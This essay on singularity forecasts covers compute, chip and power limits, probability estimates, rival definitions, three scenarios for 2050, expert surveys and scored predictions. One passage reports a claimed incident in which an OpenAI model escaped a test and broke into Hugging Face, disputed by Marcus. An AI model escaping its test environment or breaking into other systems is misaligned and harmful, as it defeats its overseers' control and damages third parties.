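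The writer Magnus Vinding gives a broader reason for doubt by contrasting two models of growth. In the first, which he attributes to Good, Vinge, Yudkowsky and others, human thinking is the main bottleneck to progress, so the economy could double within months or weeks once machines think better than people. In the second, which he prefers, thinking is one bottleneck among many, along with mining, manufacturing, energy and scientific instruments. On this view, self-improvement is not new, because people have used their best tools to make better ones for centuries, and AI that outperforms people at every mental task would roughly continue the existing trend.

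Vinding argues that tools and culture must have produced the growth, because they have changed enormously in the last 20,000 years while human brains have hardly changed. Yudkowsky takes the same fact about brains to mean that history contains no test of what better brains would do. The fact is consistent with both models, so we can't use it to decide between them.

Vinding also argues that some important technologies have little room left to improve. Electric motors, for example, are about 90 percent efficient. A reader of his essay called this cherry-picked. When it is 10°C colder outside than inside, a heat pump could in theory deliver 30 units of heat per unit of electricity, but real ones deliver about four. A typical field turns only about 0.1 percent of its sunlight into food. Vinding replied that he had not meant his examples to be representative. His second model is still a good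 reason to expect AI to change factories and farms more slowly than software. But it would make an explosion unlikely at any date, and it gives no reason to think the chance ends in 2050.

### Why computing cannot keep tripling

The supply of AI computing has grown about threefold a year, mostly because companies have spent more on it. According to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, analysts at TrendForce expect nine large cloud companies to invest $957 billion in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025. If their investment doubled every year, it would reach $122 trillion in 2033, roughly the size of the world economy.

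Companies are already running short of their own money. NDTV Profit's *Reverse Crowding Out* reports an ICICI Bank forecast that investment by the five largest American spenders will take 90 percent of their cash from operations in 2026 and 104 percent in 2027, up from about a third between 2018 and 2021. They borrow to cover the gap. The bank expects their investment to reach $1.07 trillion in 2027 and then nearly level off, reaching $1.21 trillion in 2030.

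Such forecasts have a poor record. Analysts have raised their estimates of the same five companies' 2027 investment by an average of 183 percent, according to Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates*. AI revenue could also pay for more growth. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, reports in *Will we have AGI by 2030?* that the leading AI companies' revenue is about $100 billion a year and has more than tripled annually.

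Chip production is harder to scale up than funding. AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced production capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading AI chips. One more doubling of AI chip production would use all of that capacity, and further growth would require new factories. Those factories need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips and which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

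Dylan Patel, a semiconductor analyst, estimated in a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that making enough of Nvidia's Rubin chips to fill a one-gigawatt data center takes about two million passes through a lithography machine. By his figures, a machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time, which gives about 590,000 passes a year. Making one gigawatt of chips a year therefore takes about three and a half machines.

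ASML makes about 70 lithography machines a year and, by Dylan Patel's estimate, will make just over 100 a year by 2030. The world would then have about 700, enough for 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year if none were used to make chips for phones or laptops. He expects lithography to become the tightest limit by 2028 or 2029. ASML could charge more and expand faster, but its suppliers, which make lenses and light sources that few other firms can produce, have not tried to grow quickly.

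Electricity is a less strict limit. 80,000 Hours estimates that AI will use at least 4 percent of US electricity by 2028 if chip sales stay at current levels. Another tenfold increase would raise that to 40 percent. Building that many power stations would be slow, but AI companies could afford two or three times the usual price because electricity is a small part of their costs.

Bigger projects also take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates that a company can buy tens of thousands of chips in about half a year, but needs one to two years for a large data center and four to five for a new chip factory. Every tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year. Investors want to see returns from one step before they pay for the next, so the delays add up. They would push the date when OpenAI has a trillion dollars' worth of computing from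 about 2030, on the old trend, to about 2035. Epoch AI admits that some projects go much faster; xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days.

### When will growth slow down?

Most of these analysts expect the slowdown around 2030. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that computing power, investment, data and energy can all keep growing exponentially until then. 80,000 Hours expects growth to start slowing after 2028. If ASML's output lets the world make only 20 percent more chips each year, and each chip improves by 30 percent, computing power grows by about 50 percent a year. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026) projects that yearly growth in computing power, which was 3.4-fold in the past and is about 2.2-fold now, will fall to 1.25-fold by 2031.

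| Yearly growth in computing | Doubling time | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4-fold | 7 months | 6 years |
| 2.2-fold | 11 months | 9 years |
| 1.5-fold | 21 months | 17 years |
| 1.25-fold | 3.1 years | 31 years |

At 1.5-fold a year, a thousandfold increase starting in 2030 would be complete by 2047. Even the lowest rate in the table would be very fast for almost any other industry.

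Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how slower growth in computing would affect AI's abilities. They assume that better algorithms come only from experiments, which need computing. In a slowdown, companies would therefore have less computing for training and would also find better algorithms more slowly. In their model, if the growth rate of computing halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete.

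Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months while computing triples each year. If computing grew only 1.5-fold a year, the horizon would double about every eleven months. Going from 16-hour tasks to tasks that take a person a working year requires seven doublings, which would then take more than six years instead of a little over two.

Using OpenAI's spending plans from 2025, Whitfill and colleagues projected that AI would complete month-long tasks half the time by 2033 instead of 2029. Reaching an 80 percent success rate would take seven years longer than the trend suggested. Those dates already look too late, because they are based on a period when the length of tasks AI could complete doubled every seven months, and it has since doubled faster. Whitfill and colleagues also assumed that software improvements alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. If AI researchers can make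 up for a shortage of chips, a slowdown in computing matters much less.

### A falling yearly chance

80,000 Hours concludes that human-level AI will probably come by the early 2030s or take much longer. Computing and the number of researchers are both growing unusually fast, so each year now brings more new attempts than a year in the 2040s would. 80,000 Hours expects progress to slow around 2028 to 2032 unless AI by then earns enough to pay for its own growth or does enough research to make up for the shortage of people and chips. It very roughly estimates a 40 percent chance of transformative AI within the next few years, a 30 percent chance that it arrives somewhat later but before 2036, and a 30 percent chance of everything else.

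A simple calculation shows what such a slowdown does to the 2050 claim. Suppose the chance that human-level AI arrives is 10 percent a year from 2027 to 2032 and 2 percent a year afterwards, as long as it has not arrived already. The chance that it has not arrived by the end of 2050 is:

0.9⁶ × 0.98¹⁸ = 0.53 × 0.70 = 0.37

| Period | Yearly chance | Arrives in this period | Still not here at the end |
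|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2032 | 10% | 47% | 53% |
| 2033–2050 | 2% | 16% | 37% |
| 2051–2100 | 2% | 23% | 13% |

The years up to 2032 are by far the most likely time for human-level AI to arrive. If it has not arrived by 2050, it is still more likely than not to arrive by 2100. With a 2 percent chance each year, the chance over those fifty years is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64 percent.

That 64 percent is probably too high, because decades of failure would be evidence that the problem is harder than people thought. Suppose two cases are equally likely: either the yearly figures above are right, or the true figure is a constant 0.2 percent a year. Reaching 2050 without human-level AI is much more likely in the second case, so if that happened, the probability of the second case would rise from 50 to 72 percent. The chance of human-level AI by 2100 would then be about 25 percent.

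The yearly chance might also keep falling. If it were 2 percent in the 2050s and halved every decade after that, the chance that human-level AI ever arrived would be about 33 percent. The 2050 claim requires the yearly chance to drop to zero, and slower growth in chips, power and spending gives no reason to expect that. Companies would still have far more computing in 2050 than today, and they could keep using it to look for better methods.

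## How does the definition change what counts as a correct prediction?

Two people who define the singularity differently could agree on everything that happened by 2050 and still disagree about whether a singularity had occurred. To score a prediction fairly, they would have to decide in advance what would confirm it, and by when. The table lists these criteria and deadlines for seven versions.

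| Version | What would confirm it | Date offered | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's human-level AI | AI does nearly all intellectual work about as well as people | 2029 | Not yet, though AI beats experts at some work |
| Kurzweil's singularity | People merge with AI and become about a million times more intelligent | 2045 | Not yet |
| Vinge's singularity | A mind with greater than human intelligence exists, in a machine or an enhanced person | 2005 to 2030 | Not yet, with four years left |
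| Yudkowsky's intelligence explosion | AIs design better AIs without people, faster and faster, until they are far above the human level | None | People still do most AI research |
| Mathematical singularity | Nothing could, because nobody can measure infinity | November 2026, for world population | The date has passed |
| Moment of fastest progress | Progress peaks and then slows for good | None | No lasting slowdown yet |
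| Economic singularity | The world economy doubles within a year | None | It takes about 24 years to double |

The economic threshold is one that Hanson and Christiano both use when they discuss how fast an AI takeoff might be.

Shrinking intervals can make a mathematical singularity look close. Shivam reports that Anthropic took 444 days to get from one top model to the next, then 186 days, then 73. Each gap was about 40 percent as long as the one before. If that pattern had continued, Anthropic would have released infinitely many models within the next 49 days. Instead, the gaps in 2026 averaged about 60 days.

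### Dates that have passed and dates to come

I. J. Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century, but none did. In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level intelligence in supercomputers by 2010, but ten years later he moved his date for human-level AI to 2040. Supercomputers did pass his estimate of the brain's computing power before 2010, so his first forecast was right about hardware, though not about intelligence.

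In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, an online copy of the essay that popularized the term, Vinge (1993) named specific years because he did not want a deadline that was always thirty years away. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years.

In his abstract, Vinge also made a vaguer forecast, that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023. This is hard to score because the data centers of 2023 may have been powerful enough to run such a mind, but nobody knew how to program one. His 2030 date is clearer, although he said only that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived later. If he meant that a later arrival had a 10 percent chance, a superhuman AI in 2033 would be only mild evidence against his judgment.

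Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 is the first to come due, and judges may disagree about whether it has come true. In The Week, Nick Bostrom compares current AI to a brilliant, very well-educated recruit who is always on the first day of the job, because it cannot keep learning from experience. Such an AI might prove famous theorems but be unable to do many ordinary jobs for a month.

### Three worlds in 2050

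Suppose the future turns out in one of three ways.

- **Steady.** AI reaches the human level in 2029 and is clearly superhuman by 2035. AIs then do all AI research, but new ideas get harder to find just quickly enough to cancel out the extra effort, so AI keeps improving by the same percentage each year. By 2045 people have merged with AI and are a million times more intelligent. The economy grows by 6 percent a year.
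- **Leap.** AI stays below the human level until 2041, when a company automates the last part of its research. Four months later its AI is far beyond any human mind, and progress then slows as it approaches physical limits. Robots and new factories double the world economy during 2042. Nobody has merged with AI by 2050.
- **Plateau.** AI improves fastest in 2028, then more slowly, and hardly at all after 2035. It is very useful but never reaches the human level. The economy grows by 2 percent a year.

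| Prediction | Steady | Leap | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI by 2029 (Kurzweil) | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| People merge with AI by 2045 (Kurzweil) | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Superhuman mind by 2030 (Vinge) | Five years late | Eleven years late | Wrong |
| Explosion once AI does the research (Yudkowsky) | Wrong | Right | Untested |
| Mathematical singularity | No | No | No |
| Moment of fastest progress has passed | Not yet | Yes, in 2041 | Yes, in 2028 |
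| World economy doubles within a year | No | Yes, in 2042 | No |

Superhuman AI exists in both Steady and Leap, but the two scenarios support different predictions. Steady confirms both of Kurzweil's predictions and refutes Yudkowsky's, because AIs take over the research and progress does not speed up. Leap refutes both of Kurzweil's predictions and confirms Yudkowsky's.

Kurzweil's score in Leap also depends on which of his books the judges use. Before 2045, change in Leap becomes so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly, which meets his 2005 definition, but people do not merge with AI, which his 2024 definition requires.

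Plateau does not refute Yudkowsky's claim, because the claim is about what happens after AI takes over the research. Plateau has a singularity only under the Extropians' definition, the moment of fastest progress. Steady has far better AI than Plateau but has not yet reached that moment.

### What the 2050 claim rules out

The 2050 claim applies only if no singularity has happened by then, so what it rules out also depends on the definition. In Steady, the singularity has already happened by Kurzweil's definition, so the claim rules out nothing. By Yudkowsky's definition it has not happened, so the claim rules out an intelligence explosion in 2060, even though superhuman AIs are doing all the research and a shortage of human researchers would not be an obstacle.

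In Leap, the claim that a singularity is impossible after 2050 has nothing left to rule out under Yudkowsky's definition or the economic one. But if a singularity means merging with AI, the claim implies that people can never do so, even with a superintelligence available to design the brain interfaces.

The claim that the singularity is impossible after 2050 rules out the most in Plateau. Under Vinge's definition, it excludes every kind of superhuman mind after 2050, including people whose brains biologists have improved. Limits on chips and electricity hardly affect biological improvement. Under the economic definition, the claim implies that the world economy could never double within a year after 2050, whatever the cause.

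The other two definitions give odd results. A mathematical singularity is almost certainly impossible in any year, so 2050 makes no difference. If the singularity is the moment of fastest progress, the claim means that progress will never peak if it hasn't by 2050, and so will never slow for good. That contradicts the argument for the claim, which predicts stagnation.

### Claims that the singularity has begun

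On February 23, 2025, Elon Musk said, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity" (quoted in Klainerman's 2026 paper *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*). That June, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was past the event horizon and that the takeoff had started.

Klainerman, a mathematician, defines the event horizon as the point where an AI system can keep improving itself without people. By that definition, both statements were premature. Altman himself called the use of AI in AI research only a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". Klainerman gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system. It proposes and tests changes to algorithms, including some that help train its own underlying model, but people still set its objectives.

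Altman's essay does not fit Vinge's idea of an unpredictable future either, because it makes several predictions. One was that AI systems able to produce novel insights would probably arrive in 2026. This came true in July, when, according to Shivam, Anthropic's Fable 5 model helped to produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old open problem in mathematics. If people can still forecast such advances correctly, they have not passed Vinge's event horizon.

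Altman's essay fits Kurzweil's accelerating change best, because it describes progress as "one smooth curve" and says the singularity happens "bit by bit". But if the curve is smooth, its shape gives no reason to date the start of a takeoff to June 2025.

The claims became more common in 2026. Musk said in January that "we have entered the singularity", according to Kahn, and Altman agreed in July. Shivam reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell doubted Altman believed it, because a month earlier Altman had said that AI might do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke of the "foothills of the singularity", a description that is correct as long as superhuman AI is fairly near.

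Clark's claim that the singularity is here depends on the speed of science as a whole. He cites AI's contributions to mathematics, drug discovery and laboratory automation, but he says the general speed-up will come in the next few years, so his claim is partly a forecast.

Stripe's claim could be correct only under a much weaker economic definition than the one in the first table, which requires the world economy to double in a year. Kahn reports that new sign-ups rose by 50 percent and that the number of companies formed through one of Stripe's products more than doubled. A Nasdaq Economic Institute analysis found 20 percent more one-person firms since 2025, but little change in the formation of larger ones. AI seems to be making it easier to start a business alone.

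The author James Barrat agreed with Altman for another reason. An OpenAI model had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Barrat took this as evidence that AI had "slipped from our control". In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus replied that a person had started the test with the usual safeguards off, and that people could still shut such systems down. He found that AI met none of the several definitions of the singularity he considered.

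### What surveys ask

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a December 2024 survey of people who had published at leading AI venues. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098.

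| Survey year | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. The survey team could not fully explain why the answers to the two questions differed, though some of the difference may come from how people understand the questions. Only about 10 percent of the invited researchers responded, and the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a similar difference in the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 participants.

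Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* describes polls from 2012 and 2013 in which respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050. The 2024 forecast falls within the same range, so the predicted dates have not moved steadily closer.

AI Impacts has also asked about an intelligence explosion. In the argument it asked respondents to judge, AI systems do "nearly all research and development", so progress in AI speeds up technology, including AI itself. Within five years, this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster. In the 2016 survey, 12 percent of respondents thought the argument was quite likely to be broadly correct, 17 percent likely, 21 percent about even, 24 percent unlikely and 26 percent quite unlikely. The question is unusually clear because it includes a speed and a time limit. However, the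 loop only "could" have this effect, so someone might agree with the argument without expecting it to happen.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with researchers at leading AI companies and others who had published on self-improvement, who disagreed about whether an intelligence explosion was possible and when it might come. The study defines an explosion as AI developing better AI, faster each time, "resulting in exponential growth in AI capabilities". Several measures of AI already grow exponentially. Cunningham and colleagues use the term only for growth that becomes infinite. So in 2026 "intelligence explosion" could mean growth already visible in the data or growth that will almost certainly never happen.

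*Introducing LEAP*, which presents an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms every software engineer and develops cancer cures by itself. The average expert gave slow progress 28 percent, which leaves 49 percent for something in between. One reader objected that this summary misreported the experts' answers. The rapid scenario would also be difficult to score if AI cured cancers but wrote mediocre novels.

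Economists and AI specialists generally expect growth well short of an economic singularity. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes a 2026 survey of 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and 401 members of the public. Even if AI progressed rapidly, only the AI industry specialists expected growth above 4 percent a year. At 4 percent, an economy takes nearly 18 years to double. Most of these people could therefore be right about the economy even if Kurzweil is right about AI.

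### How recent forecasts have scored

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

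| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
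| Large effects on GDP and employment | None by now (most forecasters) | None so far |

Forecasters were too cautious about what AI could do but right about its effect on the economy as a whole. Their forecasts were therefore sensible under a definition based only on GDP, but missed an acceleration under one based only on capability.

The largest error was in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, until about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Formal validation could take several years, but Todd notes that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2025 a quarter of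 surveyed experts gave an 81 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30 percent. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

Forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual result was 40.7 percent. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the forecast was 60 percent and the result was 72.6 percent. The largest error was on Cybench, a hacking test, where the forecast was 20 points too low.

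We can learn little from these forecasts about an explosion itself. The best test is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised this to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. But AI could keep matching the early part of the scenario without an explosion ever following, because people have done most of the research behind the progress so far.

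### Does vagueness protect the predictions?

Even the Stripe founders call the singularity a "fuzzy and perhaps overworked" term in their letter, Kahn notes. Someone who predicts "a singularity by 2050" without defining it can claim to be right in all three worlds, since each contains a singularity by at least one definition. A skeptic can use the mathematical definition to call the same prediction wrong in all three.

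In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) defends the term "singularity" against the charge that it is incoherent. He argues that all careful accounts of a singularity by mid-century share three features: superintelligence, acceleration and a discontinuity in human history. These criteria answer the charge well, and they exclude both Plateau and Stripe's surge in new businesses. They are less useful for scoring predictions, because Eden allows the discontinuity to last anywhere from a few hours to several decades. Leap clearly has all three features. Whether Steady does depends on how the judges measure acceleration and whether they count a change spread over decades as a discontinuity.

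Bostrom offers a different defense, which is that people might enter a singularity without noticing, just as someone who falls into a large black hole notices nothing special when crossing the event horizon. This could explain why observers disagree at the time. But the claim still needs consequences that somebody could check later, or nothing would distinguish people who had entered a singularity from people who had not.

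Shivam thinks recursive self-improvement can in principle provide a clear test, because a system either designs its successor without human direction or doesn't. In practice, automation is a matter of degree, and the date could differ by years depending on whether the threshold is automating 50, 90 or 100 percent of a company's research. Any of these thresholds would work if forecasters chose it beforehand.

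Kurzweil deserves credit for naming dates, which make his predictions easier to refute. Yudkowsky gives no date, but this is not necessarily evasive, since an engineer can say that a bridge will collapse under 100 tons without knowing when such a load will cross it. His claim would be wrong if AI took over all AI research and progress did not accelerate, as in Steady. Until AI takes over that research, however long that takes, the claim can't be confirmed or refuted.
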